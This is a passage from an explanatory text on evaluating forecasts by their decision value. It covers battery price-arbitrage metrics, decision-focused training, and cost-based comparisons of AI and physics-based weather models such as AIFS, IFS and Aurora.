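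Le Gal La Salle and colleagues also applied the method to a virtual 1 MW solar plant that sold its power a day ahead in three countries in 2017. The probabilistic forecast was a corrected ECMWF ensemble, and the point forecast was the ensemble mean.

| Forecast | France | Portugal | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 4.7% | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| Probabilistic | 68.9% | 69.7% | 67.0% |

In Portugal, most critical ratios were near the middle of the range between 0 and 1, so the probabilistic forecast added little. In France, most of the weight was on ratios close to 0 or 1, and the point forecast had almost no value by this measure.

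The French result should be treated with some caution because the simulated seller knew the imbalance penalties in advance. One would expect ratios of 0 and 1 under two-price settlement, which penalises only surpluses in some hours and only shortfalls in others. A seller who knew which would be penalised could avoid every penalty by promising full capacity or nothing, without any weather forecast. Real sellers must estimate the average penalties, as the wind farm did, and so usually face less extreme ratios. For them, the advantage of a probabilistic forecast would probably be much smaller than 64 percentage points.

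## When to charge and discharge a battery

A battery operator who trades electricity can earn the maximum even if the forecast is badly wrong about the level of prices, as long as it ranks the hours correctly by price. A town that has to pay for flood protection, by contrast, needs to know how high the river will rise.

A battery operator buys power when it is cheap, stores it for a few hours and sells it when it is expensive. On the day-ahead market, the operator must use a forecast of the next day's hourly prices to choose when to buy and sell.

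### Why order matters more than level

Suppose a day has only four hours, with prices of €20, €40, €90 and €100 per MWh. A battery can store 1 MWh, takes an hour to charge or discharge, and loses no energy. The operator buys in the hour with the lowest forecast price and sells in the hour with the highest.

| Forecast | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | MAE | Trade | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
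| Perfect | 20 | 40 | 90 | 100 | 0 | Buy in hour 1, sell in hour 4 | €80 |
| A | 50 | 70 | 120 | 130 | 30 | Buy in hour 1, sell in hour 4 | €80 |
| B | 35 | 30 | 98 | 95 | 9.5 | Buy in hour 2, sell in hour 3 | €50 |

Forecast A is €30 too high in every hour, but the operator still makes as much as with perfect information. Forecast B has less than a third of A's average error, but it puts the two cheap hours in the wrong order, and the two expensive ones as well, which costs the operator €30.

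An error in the level cancels out because the operator sells what the battery has stored. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, give the exact relationship for a battery that loses some energy. If the operator buys $T$ MWh in a day and the battery gives back a share $\eta$ of it, adding $k$ to every price changes the day's profit by

$$-k\,(1-\eta)\,T$$

With $\eta=0.9$, forecast A's €30 error would make a 1 MWh trade look only €3 less profitable than it is.

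The size of the gap between prices matters too, because trading wears out the battery and may incur grid fees. Suppose these costs come to €60 per MWh. With forecast A, the operator correctly expects a gap of €80, trades and earns €20. With forecast B, the operator expects a gap of €68 and also trades, but the actual gap is €50, so the operator loses €10.

### Which measures track battery income

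Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, tested how well different accuracy measures predict a battery's income. They made 192 forecasts of German prices for 2020 to 2024, using linear regressions, small neural networks, and regressions that select inputs from a long list. They varied each model's specification and the amount of past data it used. They simulated two 3 MWh batteries, one that charges in an hour and one that takes three, each trading once a day.

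The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the forecasts matched their ranking by profit, on average over one-year periods. A value of 1 means a perfect match.

| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| MAE | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Error dispersion | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation with actual prices | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Hour deviation | 0.76 | 0.84 |
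| Price deviation | 0.96 | 0.90 |

*Error dispersion* is low when errors are small or move together across the day, as forecast A's errors do. *Rank correlation* compares the order of the forecast prices with the order of the actual prices, and is 1 for forecast A and 0.6 for forecast B. *Hour deviation* is the number of hours by which the forecast misplaces the cheapest hour, plus the same number for the most expensive hour. Forecast B misplaces each by one hour, so its hour deviation is 2. *Price deviation* measures the same two mistakes in money, so for forecast B it is €20 + €10 = €30.

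The 0.96 for price deviation is unsurprising, because for a one-hour battery this measure is almost the same as lost profit. In the example, both are €30. The result for rank correlation is more useful, because an evaluator can calculate that measure without knowing anything about the battery.

Even the better measures can stop tracking profit when the market changes. As Germany added solar power, prices began to dip around midday as well as at night. A forecast that puts the lowest price in the wrong dip can be ten hours out but cost the operator almost nothing. For the one-hour battery, the correlation between hour deviation and profit fell from 0.75 to 0.1 within a year. Rank correlation also became a poor guide to profit for that battery, with a correlation of only 0.26 by the end of 2024. The correlation between price deviation and profit stayed above 0.9 throughout.

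The choice of forecast substantially affected earnings. In 2024, an operator with the one-hour battery would have earned €109 a day per MWh by knowing all prices in advance, €103 using the best of the 192 forecasts and €83 using the worst.

### Bidding at quantiles

A trader with a probabilistic forecast can also set price limits. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024) use a three-step strategy in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*.

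1. Pick the cheapest and the most expensive hour according to the median forecast.
2. Choose a prediction interval, say 80%. Bid to buy in the cheap hour at the top of its interval (the 90% quantile), and offer to sell in the expensive hour at the bottom of its interval (the 10% quantile).
3. Trade at the market price if it is within the limits.

The limits block trades at unexpectedly bad prices. Several research groups have used the profit from this strategy to compare probabilistic forecasts. But Hirsch and Ziel (2026) show in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices* that a wrong forecast can earn more than the true distribution. They assume that either both orders go through or neither does, so the expected profit is the probability that both go through multiplied by the average profit when they do.

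A forecaster who exaggerates the uncertainty gives the trader looser limits. More trades go through, and although the extra ones are less profitable than the rest, they may still be worth making. Suppose the prices in the two hours are independent and follow bell curves, the battery loses no energy, and the trader uses 80% intervals. The expected profit per MWh is then:

| Stated spread | Mean prices €50 and €100, standard deviation €10 | Mean prices €90 and €100, standard deviation €20 |
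|---|---|---|
| Half the true spread | €32.1 | €15.1 |
| True spread | €43.7 | €14.4 |
| Twice the true spread | €49.8 | €10.5 |

When the mean prices are €50 and €100, trading is profitable almost every day. Limits based on the true forecast block the trade on 19% of days, when it would have earned €33 on average. When the mean prices are €90 and €100, many trades lose money, and the trader does better with limits tighter than those based on the true forecast. The true forecast is not the best in either case because the strategy sets each limit without checking whether the trade as a whole would be profitable. A forecaster paid according to this profit would have a reason to misstate the uncertainty, which a proper scoring rule is designed to prevent.

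This casts some doubt on Serafin and Uniejewski's main finding. Each day, they chose one of nine models based on its performance over the previous 30 days. Profit per MWh was highest when they judged the models by how often actual prices had been within both trading limits, and lower when they used pinball loss. But a model can do well on the first measure just by producing wide distributions. Wide limits also had an advantage in their simulation because one order could go through without the other. This could leave the battery full or empty, and the trader then had to place an extra order the next day at the market price.

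### Dependence between hours

Quantile bids also don't account for the tendency of prices in different hours to rise and fall together. If every price turns out €40 higher than forecast, the price gap between the two hours is unchanged. The trade would be as profitable as expected, but the buy order fails because the price is above its limit. If the trader buys at the 60% quantile and sells at the 40% quantile, both orders go through on 36% of days when the two prices are independent, but on only 20% when they are perfectly correlated.

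Separate hourly distributions also can't show how risky a trade is. If the prices in the buying and selling hours have standard deviations $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_s$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the gap is

$$\sigma_b^2+\sigma_s^2-2\rho\,\sigma_b\sigma_s$$

Suppose the prices in the charging and discharging hours each have a standard deviation of €20, and the expected gap between them is €30. If the prices are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of about €28 and the trade loses money 14% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is about €13 and the chance of a loss is below 1%. The hourly distributions are identical in both cases, so a trader who has only those can't tell how risky the trade is.

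To see the difference, the trader needs a joint forecast, such as an ensemble in which each scenario contains all 24 prices. The trader can then calculate any schedule's profit in each scenario and choose the schedule with the highest average profit, or the one that does best in bad scenarios.

### Why profit is a weak test

Using a joint forecast in this way removes the incentive to exaggerate. If a trader maximises expected profit, no forecast can do better on average than the true distribution, but Hirsch and Ziel show that many wrong forecasts can do equally well. For a one-hour battery that trades once a day, a forecast only has to identify the best hour to buy and the best hour to sell. The forecast prices for the other 22 hours can be almost anything between the prices forecast for those two.

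A forecast that passes this test may fail as soon as the battery changes. Suppose a day has six hours.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 20 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Forecast | 20 | 70 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 100 |

With a one-hour battery, the operator buys in hour 1 and sells in hour 6, earning the maximum profit of €80 per MWh. A battery that takes two hours to charge needs two cheap hours and two expensive ones. The operator would buy in hours 1 and 3 and sell in hours 4 and 6, earning an average of €45 per MWh instead of the possible €70. A forecast can also work better for a two-hour battery than for a one-hour battery. In the earlier four-hour example, a two-hour battery would earn the same with forecast B as with forecast A, because B's ordering is wrong only among hours that this battery would use anyway.

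### Results from the German market

Hirsch and Ziel compared seven forecasting models on German prices from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023. They simulated a 10 MWh battery that took one, two or four hours to charge and could run one or two cycles a day. Some simulated traders maximised expected profit, while risk-averse traders maximised the average profit in the worst scenarios, such as the worst 10%.

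Traders who maximised expected profit earned the most when they used the models with the best statistical scores. Maciejowska and colleagues found only weak correlations, perhaps because their models differed far less in accuracy than Hirsch and Ziel's, where the MAE was €14.7 per MWh for the best model and €69.8 for climatology. Accuracy may help to reject bad forecasts but be of little use for choosing among good ones.

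Profit was a misleading guide for risk-averse traders. The table shows four of the models, used by traders who focused on the worst 10% of scenarios. If a model describes the risk correctly, the day's profit should fall below the model's stated 10% quantile on 10% of days.

| Model | CRPS | Days below the stated 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 56.3 | 6–7% |
| Regression with resampled past errors | 13.5 | 32–33% |
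| Distributional model, hours independent | 10.8 | 22–25% |
| Distributional model, hours dependent | 10.8 | 16–19% |

These traders made the highest profits with the regression, although its CRPS was a quarter worse than that of the distributional models and it badly understated the risk. Cautious traders give up some profit to avoid losses. They probably gave up less with the regression because it made trades look safer than they were, which led them to take risks they had wanted to avoid.

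The two distributional models in the table have the same CRPS because their hourly distributions are identical, but they differ on scores for the whole day. The *energy score*, which extends the CRPS to all 24 prices at once, improved by only 3.5% when the model included dependence between hours. The *variogram score*, which is based on price differences between pairs of hours, improved by 21%. It is more sensitive to the price gaps a battery trader depends on, but it is not strictly proper, so it can't replace the other scores.

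The comparison also depended on how many orders traders could place. When Hirsch and Ziel allowed only one order to buy and one to sell each day, modelling the dependence between hours seemed more important than it was. Risk-averse traders earned more when they could spread their trades over up to 24 orders, especially if they used climatology or the model that treated hours as independent.

Hirsch and Ziel therefore recommend another check alongside proper scores and profit. The trader chooses trades with one model, forecasts the profit from those trades with every model, and scores the forecasts. If other models predict the profit better than the model used to choose the trades, the trader should be wary of trades chosen with that model. The distributional models did best on this check, including for trades chosen with other models.

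### When a joint forecast raises profit

Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, found that better joint forecasts can increase profits. They simulated a 1 MWh, one-hour battery in Germany and Spain from 2022 to 2024. Their method starts with a point forecast for each hour and adds all 24 hourly errors from a past day to create one scenario. Repeating this with many past days produces an ensemble that preserves the dependence between hours.

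The trader picks the pair of hours with the highest median profit, but doesn't trade if the probability of a loss is above a chosen limit. For comparison, Weron and Maciejowska simulated two other traders. One used only the point forecast and didn't trade when it implied a loss. The other had a distribution for each hour but treated the hours as independent. The table shows the results when each trade cost €40 per MWh. Profit is a percentage of the profit possible with perfect information, and the bad-day result is the 5% quantile of profit on days with a trade.

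| Forecast | Profit, Germany | Bad-day result, Germany | Profit, Spain | Bad-day result, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 83.0% | −€21.8 | 61.4% | −€27.9 |
| Separate hourly distributions | 81.0% | −€18.1 | 61.6% | −€22.2 |
| Joint scenarios | 85.5% | −€13.8 | 67.0% | −€21.4 |

Most of the benefit came from knowing when not to trade. With perfect information, the operator would have traded on 57% of days in Spain. With the point forecast, the operator traded on 75% of days, and with joint scenarios on 63%. When trading was free, there was rarely a reason not to trade, and the joint scenarios brought half a percentage point more than the point forecast in Germany and almost a percentage point less in Spain.

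Comparing separate hourly distributions with joint scenarios shows how much the dependence between hours matters. In Germany, the separate distributions had a slightly better CRPS for hourly prices. But when Weron and Maciejowska used both to forecast the profit from every possible pair of hours, the CRPS of the separate distributions was 12% worse. The separate distributions overstated the uncertainty of the price gap between hours, and the trader who used them earned less.

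The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Weron and Maciejowska report each probabilistic method with the loss limit that was most profitable over the same three years. A trader would have to choose the limit in advance. In Germany, however, the joint scenarios and a simpler version of them beat the other probabilistic methods at every limit except the strictest.

This study shows that a forecast of the right quantity can raise profit, which is compatible with Hirsch and Ziel's warning against judging a forecast by its profit. The results for one of the study's other methods support that warning. That method took its errors from the same data used to fit the model, which made its distributions too narrow, and it had the worst CRPS for German hourly prices. At a cost of €40, it still earned more in Germany than every method except the joint scenarios and their simpler version.

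### Training a model on the cost of decisions

The usual approach, *predict-then-optimise*, is to train a model to forecast accurately and then feed its forecast into a program that finds the best schedule. *Decision-focused learning* instead trains the model on how well the resulting schedule performs.

Profit changes in jumps as the forecast changes. In the four-hour example, raising forecast B's price for hour 4 from €95 to €96 doesn't change profit, because the operator still sells in hour 3. Once that price passes €98, the operator sells in hour 4 instead, and profit rises from €50 to €60. This makes training difficult, because most methods adjust a model in small steps, and a small step usually has no effect on profit.

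Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022) proposed a substitute called the *SPO+ loss*, which changes gradually. Let $p$ be the actual prices and $\hat p$ the forecast. Write $V(x)$ for the best possible profit at prices $x$, and $W$ for what the best schedule at the actual prices would earn if the forecast prices came true. In the form that Mukherjee and Panda use for batteries, the loss equals

$$V(p)+V(2\hat p-p)-2W$$

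For forecast B, $2\hat p-p$ gives prices of 50, 20, 106 and 90, at which the best profit is 86. The best schedule at the actual prices, buying in hour 1 and selling in hour 4, would earn 95 − 35 = 60 at the forecast prices. The loss is 80 + 86 − 2 × 60 = 46. It is never smaller than the profit the operator misses, which here is €30. Raising the forecast for hour 4 by €1 now reduces the loss by 2, which gives the training method a direction in which to adjust the forecast. Forecast A has a loss of zero.

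Mukherjee and Panda tested five decision-focused variants on 1,158 days of the Indian day-ahead market. A plain average of three statistical forecasts led to more profit than any of them, beating the best variant by about 47,000 rupees per MW a year, or 0.7% of the profit with perfect information. The difference is small, but the average is also much simpler to produce.

The decision-focused forecasts got the overall level of prices wrong, because the level hardly affects a battery's schedule and the training therefore did little to correct it. They were off by about 2,450 rupees per MWh after short training runs and about 430 after longer ones. Such an error would be nearly harmless if operators used the forecasts unchanged, but India caps electricity prices, and operators may lower any forecast above the cap to the cap.

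Mukherjee and Panda illustrate the harm with two periods, a cap of 10 and a trading cost of 4. The actual prices are 5 and 10, and the forecast is 7 and 14. The forecast gap of 7 is greater than the trading cost, so the operator trades and earns 1. Capping the forecast changes it to 7 and 10, which narrows the gap to 3, so the operator doesn't trade. The cap reduces the mean squared error from 10 to 2 but eliminates the profit. Taking the level from a separate model helped in exploratory tests.

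Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026) got much better results from decision-focused training in *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*. They studied a small power network in Milan with solar panels, a battery and electric car charging. The operator fixes the battery's schedule a day ahead, using forecasts of demand and solar output, then buys or sells power to cover the difference. If the connection to the main grid can't supply enough, some users lose power, at a high cost.

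Training on cost reduced operating costs by 3.8% under normal conditions and by 30.6% when the grid connection was limited, although the forecasts had larger errors. The contrast with India makes sense because running short costs far more than having spare power. A model trained on cost can therefore learn to leave a safety margin, as the football club did when it printed more programmes than it expected to sell. The forecasts trained for accuracy were single numbers, and a probabilistic forecast with an explicit margin might have achieved some of the same saving.

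A less drastic option is to keep an ordinary accuracy measure and add a penalty for the mistakes that matter most. Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, forecast the price gap $y$ between two hours directly and trained their model to minimise the average of

$$|\hat y-y|+\max(0,\,-3y\hat y)$$

The loss's second term applies only when the forecast gap has the wrong sign, which would lead the trader to buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one. If the actual gap is 2, forecasts of 5 and −1 both have an absolute error of 3, but the loss is 3 for the forecast of 5 and 9 for the forecast of −1. On German prices from 2021 to 2024, training on this loss usually led to higher profit per trade, and higher profit relative to its variability, than training on squared, absolute, percentage or asymmetric errors.

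### When the battery or the market changes

The alternative is to train the model on a proper score and leave the decision until later. In *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*, Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the energy score to generate possible paths for German prices in the last hours before delivery. Using these paths to decide when to sell a fixed amount of power earned more than using two established statistical methods. The test did not include a battery, but it shows that a model can produce profitable forecasts without being trained on the trading strategy.

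Such a forecast is easier to reuse. If the company replaces a one-hour battery with a four-hour one, it can run the same price scenarios through a new optimisation. A model trained on the old battery's profits may have learned little about the additional hours that matter for the new one. Hirsch and Ziel therefore think the case for training on decisions is strongest when the application is stable, and prefer a general-purpose forecast when a company's assets may change. They also suggest ranking models by a weighted combination of a proper score and profit.

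Market changes make both approaches harder. European day-ahead trading has moved from hourly to quarter-hourly prices, so a model now has to forecast 96 prices a day instead of 24. Decision-focused training must also solve a larger scheduling problem repeatedly as the model learns. A new price cap or a midday glut of solar power can also make past profits a poor guide to future ones.

The choice also depends on who uses the forecast. The Milan network has one battery and a heavy penalty for shortages, which makes it a good candidate for decision-focused training. Maciejowska and colleagues point out that many energy companies buy their forecasts from outside suppliers and can't retrain the models. The same forecast may also serve power station planners, traders and risk managers, whose costs differ. Companies that buy forecasts can still use rank correlation or price deviation to choose among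 them, as long as they keep checking that the measure tracks their profits.

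## Choosing between an AI and a physics-based weather model

People who depend on the weather usually have to choose among forecasts that others produce. Since 2025, ECMWF has run a physics-based model and an AI model side by side. The physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The AI model, the AIFS, was trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Kocsis and Baran (2026) report in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* that the AIFS produces a forecast ten times faster than the IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

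AI and physics-based models often have similar scores. Raeth and Ludwig tested whether similar scores also mean equally good decisions.

### Three simulated decisions

They compared the IFS ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen (Arches), an AI model that generates each scenario one day at a time. Both provided 50 scenarios for each forecast in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. The simulated users chose the action with the lowest average cost across the 50 scenarios.

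- **Frost.** A European farmer decides whether to protect plants. Unprotected plants die at or below a critical temperature, which the researchers varied from −4°C to 4°C. They are safe from 3°C above it, and suffer partial damage in between.
- **Heat.** A health authority faces the same kind of choice, with critical temperatures from 30°C to 38°C.
- **Wind.** An offshore wind farm promises 10%, 20% or any further multiple of 10% of its capacity, or switches off its turbines at a small fixed cost. It earns nothing extra for a surplus and pays a penalty for a shortfall.

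In the frost and heat tasks, the penalty is up to $10r$ for a missed event and up to $10(1-r)$ for unnecessary protection, where $r$ lies between 0 and 1. If there were no partial damage, the farmer should protect whenever the probability of frost is above $1-r$, so $r=0.6$ corresponds to a cost-loss ratio of 0.4.

### Expected and realised costs

The realised cost is what a user pays once the weather is known. *Decision calibration* concerns whether the user could have anticipated it. A forecast has this property if the cost that a user expects under the forecast, for the action they choose, matches the cost they incur. The difference is the *cost gap*:

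$$C_{\text{gap}}=\left|C_{\text{expected}}-C_{\text{realised}}\right|$$

Suppose frost comes on 20 nights out of 100, a missed frost costs a farmer 6 and unnecessary protection costs 4. If the forecast is 20% every night, the farmer leaves the plants unprotected and expects to lose 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 a night. The average loss is also 1.2, so the gap between expected and actual loss is zero. If the forecast is 0% every night, the farmer still leaves the plants unprotected and loses 1.2 a night on average, but expects to lose nothing. The gap is then 1.2, and the farmer might go without insurance because of it.

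But a small gap doesn't guarantee good decisions. If a wind farm switches off its turbines, its operator knows the cost exactly, so the gap is zero even on a day when the farm could have earned a lot.

Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap separately for every forecast and then averaged the gaps, because averaging the costs first can hide errors that cancel out. But this version can favour the wrong forecast:

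| Forecast every night | Expected cost | Realised cost | Gap between average costs | Average of nightly gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.92 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The correct forecast has the larger nightly gap between expected and actual loss, because the farmer expects to lose 1.2 but always loses either 0 or 6. Scoring forecasts by the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome also favours false certainty. The realised costs are therefore the more reliable part of the results.

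### Where the rankings changed

The table shows how the results with Arches differed from those with the IFS.

| Decision | Days ahead | Cost gap with Arches | Realised cost with Arches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, low critical temperatures | 15 | up to 19% smaller | up to 15% lower |
| Frost, higher critical temperatures | 15 | up to 15% larger | up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high critical temperatures | 10 | up to 18% smaller | up to 9% lower |
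| Wind | 1 to 15 | small differences in both directions | slightly lower |

At 15 days, the two models had similar CRPS for temperature, but a farmer with hardy crops would have done better with Arches, and one with frost-sensitive crops might have done better with the IFS. The CRPS covers all temperatures, so a model's advantage on very cold nights can cancel out its disadvantage on milder ones.

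A simple bias could also produce such differences. If a model's forecasts are slightly too cold, the farmer protects too often, which does little harm when protection is cheap. Raeth and Ludwig consider this unlikely to be the main cause, because the differences persisted when both kinds of mistake cost the same, and their calibration check found no systematic bias 10 to 15 days ahead. But that check pools all temperatures, so a model that was too warm on very cold nights and too cold on mild ones could still pass it.

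In the heat task, Arches did better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. With a critical temperature of 36°C, the choice of model made no difference at many places in central Europe because it never got hot enough there for either forecast to trigger protection.

The next-day forecast matters most to the wind farm because it sells most of its power a day ahead. At that range, the IFS had a slightly better CRPS, but Arches led to slightly lower costs. The IFS also slightly overestimated wind speeds, which would lead a wind farm to promise too much power.

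Raeth and Ludwig conjecture that ranking models by score and ranking them by the decisions they lead to give more similar results when a decision depends on the whole range of outcomes and errors cost about the same for every action. A farmer needs accurate probabilities near one temperature, while a wind farm chooses how much power to promise from most of its output range, which is closer to what the CRPS measures. The conjecture is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single wind task in which the models hardly differed. The football club example also showed that using the whole range isn't enough when costs are unequal.

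### Why every cost function gives a proper score

The link between scores and decisions is closer than these results might suggest. Score a forecast $F$ by what the best action under it, $a^*(F)$, turns out to cost:

$$S(F,y)=c(a^*(F),y)$$

Suppose a forecaster believes $F$ but reports $G$. The user then takes the action $a^*(G)$, and by the forecaster's own beliefs

$$\mathbb{E}_F[c(a^*(G),Y)]\;\ge\;\min_a\mathbb{E}_F[c(a,Y)]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_F[c(a^*(F),Y)]$$

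The score is proper because forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. It is usually not strictly proper, because different probabilities can lead to the same decision. A farmer who acts only when the forecast probability is above 40% does nothing at either 5% or 35%, so both forecasts get the same score.

Conversely, every proper score comes from a cost function. If a user's action is to announce a probability distribution and their cost is the resulting score, their best action is to announce the distribution they believe. The CRPS has a more natural interpretation as the combined costs of the road authorities, with their cost-loss ratios and temperature thresholds evenly spread, so choosing a weather model by its CRPS means choosing the one that is best for them as a group.

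A user who knows their costs can instead work out what they would have done with each model's past forecasts and compare the total costs. Most days add nothing to this comparison because both models would have led to the same action. If a farmer has only ten nights a year when the actions might differ, it could take many years to identify the better model. With a short record, a score that gives extra weight to temperatures near the farmer's threshold may be a better guide than either the CRPS or realised costs.

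### Weak points of the comparison

Raeth and Ludwig could not find a published, explicit cost function for any weather decision, so they made up a range of plausible ones. Trying a range supports their conclusion that small changes in a task can reverse the ranking, but the individual percentages mean less. The "up to" figures are also the largest of many noisy differences across combinations of temperature and cost ratio, so they tend to be overestimates.

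One year contains only about 24 separate 15-day periods. A cold spell can cover much of Europe, so the data from thousands of grid points are far from independent. The grid was also coarse, with points about 165 km apart from north to south. The researchers reduced the IFS to this resolution to match Arches, and so removed local detail that a farmer in a frosty valley might need.

The researchers also checked the two models against slightly different records of the weather. They compared the IFS with ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and Arches with ERA5, a later reconstruction of past weather on which Arches had been trained. If one dataset had 20 frosts and the other 19, a farmer who never protected crops would have 5% lower costs in the second, even with identical forecasts. Some of the reported differences are not much larger than 5%.

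Starting a forecast from ERA5 can give an AI model a further advantage, because ERA5 may include observations that arrived too late for a real forecast. This advantage is probably small at long range. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) reports that starting a newer AI ensemble from an operational analysis instead of ERA5 worsened its CRPS by 9% to 14% on the first day but by less than 1.5% after day ten.

Finally, the simulated users were perfectly rational and acted on the raw ensembles without correcting them. Real users make mistakes, but they can also correct a model's known errors before acting on its forecasts.

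### Misses and false alarms

Studies of extreme weather disagree about whether AI or physics-based models do better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to the choice of score. It compares single forecasts for record heat, cold and wind in 2022 from ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model (HRES) and three AI models.

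HRES, the physics-based model, generally scored best when the test covered only cases where a record occurred. That test ignores false alarms, so it rewards a model for predicting extremes too often. On a second score, which penalised a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, the AI models did better at longer ranges. Developers usually train AI models to minimise average error, which encourages forecasts close to the middle of the distribution.

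For every 100 heat records, HRES predicted 53, missed 47 and gave 99 false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted 27, missed 73 and gave 11 false alarms. We can use these counts to calculate the costs for a user who acts on every predicted record. The table sets the loss from each record without protection at 1 and assumes that protection prevents the whole loss, so a user who never acted would lose 100.

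| Cost-loss ratio | Cost with HRES | Cost with Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62 | 77 |
| 0.3 | 93 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 123 | 92 |

HRES is the better choice for ratios below about 0.23 and Aurora for those above it. For cold and wind records, the two models break even at about 0.33. The counts combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead, so the exact break-even points would differ for a real user.

Biegert and colleagues also found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. A city where protection is cheap might therefore do well with Aurora if it issued a warning whenever the forecast came close to a record, not only when it exceeded one.

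An ensemble lets each user choose the probability at which to act. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single AI forecast for the next day had value only for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while an AI ensemble had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.89. The ensemble's advantage was smaller for wind, and from day seven neither forecast had any value for predicting unusually strong winds.

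*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* reports that a small AI model delivered more economic value than operational ensembles, but all the models were of limited help to users with cost-loss ratios below 0.01 when the event involved rain or wind. Some real decisions have ratios not far above that. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) used AI forecasts to decide when to send out crews to repair power lines, and found that relative economic value (REV) peaked at a ratio of 0.022. The peak REV fell only from 0.38 one day ahead to 0.30 five days ahead, so a utility that needs time to assemble its crews could still benefit from an early forecast.

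### Repeated misses and lost trust

So far, every miss has caused the same loss. Suppose two forecasts each miss three dangerously hot days, and an isolated miss causes a loss of 100. If the first forecast's misses are weeks apart, the total loss is 300. If the second forecast misses three days in a row and the loss doubles each day as hospitals fill up, the total is 100 + 200 + 400 = 700. Both forecasts have the same hit rate and false alarm rate, so they have the same ordinary REV.

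*From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) extended REV with penalties for consecutive misses and for repeated false alarms, which can make people stop responding to warnings. There is some evidence that false alarms have this effect. *AWARE* (2025), a study of emergency alerts, cites research that links false alarms in severe weather to less protective action and less trust in later warnings.

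Lost trust can change which model a city should use. Suppose a heat warning costs the city \$10,000 and prevents \$80,000 of harm if everyone responds. The counts for heat records imply that warnings based on HRES would save about \$2.7 million per 100 records, compared with \$1.8 million for Aurora. If the many false alarms from HRES halved the response to its warnings, its saving would fall to \$0.6 million. Even a city with cheap protection could then save more by using Aurora, which forecasts records less often.

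The full study, *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, compared HRES with the AIFS in cities exposed to extreme weather. In some southern European cities, HRES caught more events, which made it the better choice when protection was cheap, while the AIFS gave fewer false alarms, which made it better when protection was expensive. The record-breaking events of 2022 showed the same pattern.

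Devdiscourse's *AI and Traditional Forecasts Deliver Different Economic Benefits, Study Finds* reports that the AIFS often had more value for temperature decisions in Bangkok and Mumbai, while HRES did better in Rome and Athens. Wind forecasts were generally worth less than temperature forecasts, and sometimes worth nothing when the cost of repeated errors rose quickly.

The rankings for individual cities are less certain than the general pattern. *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts* (2026) covers only about a year of forecasts, from early 2024 to early 2025, and a single city has few extremes in that time. It also compares both models against ERA5, which may have favoured the AI model, the AIFS, because ECMWF had used the same data to train it. The penalties for repeated errors were also assumed.

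### Today's operational ensembles

Both models in Raeth and Ludwig's comparison are now out of date. In tests on 2022 weather, *Sonny-ENS* had a lower (better) CRPS than the IFS ensemble for 96% of combinations of variable and lead time. It also did better than Arches at every lead time, averaged over five upper-air variables. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the largest improvement in the IFS's skill in over a decade.

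The same evaluation found that the AIFS had errors 5% to 15% lower than the IFS for most variables up to 15 days ahead. It was much better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones but tended to underestimate their intensity. A port manager who needs to know whether a storm will arrive may therefore prefer the AIFS, while an engineer who needs the maximum wind speed has reason to be careful with it. ECMWF's member states also find machine-learning forecasts less "jumpy" from one run to the next, which should help users for whom reversing a decision is expensive.

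The AI model's advantage doesn't extend to every local forecast. Kocsis and Baran compared wind forecasts from the AIFS and IFS ensembles at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. The raw IFS forecasts were substantially better at every range. One likely reason is that the AIFS ensemble has a grid spacing of 31 km, compared with 9 km for the IFS, and wind near the ground depends heavily on local terrain. After the researchers corrected each ensemble using its past errors, the gap shrank considerably, and the IFS remained significantly better mostly at short range.

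Users can combine AI and physics-based models. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) found that calibration improved an AI ensemble and a physics-based ensemble by similar amounts, and that calibrating them before blending also improved the blend. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) combined the models more closely. They steered the large-scale weather patterns in the physics-based IFS ensemble towards those of an AI ensemble and let the IFS determine the smaller details.

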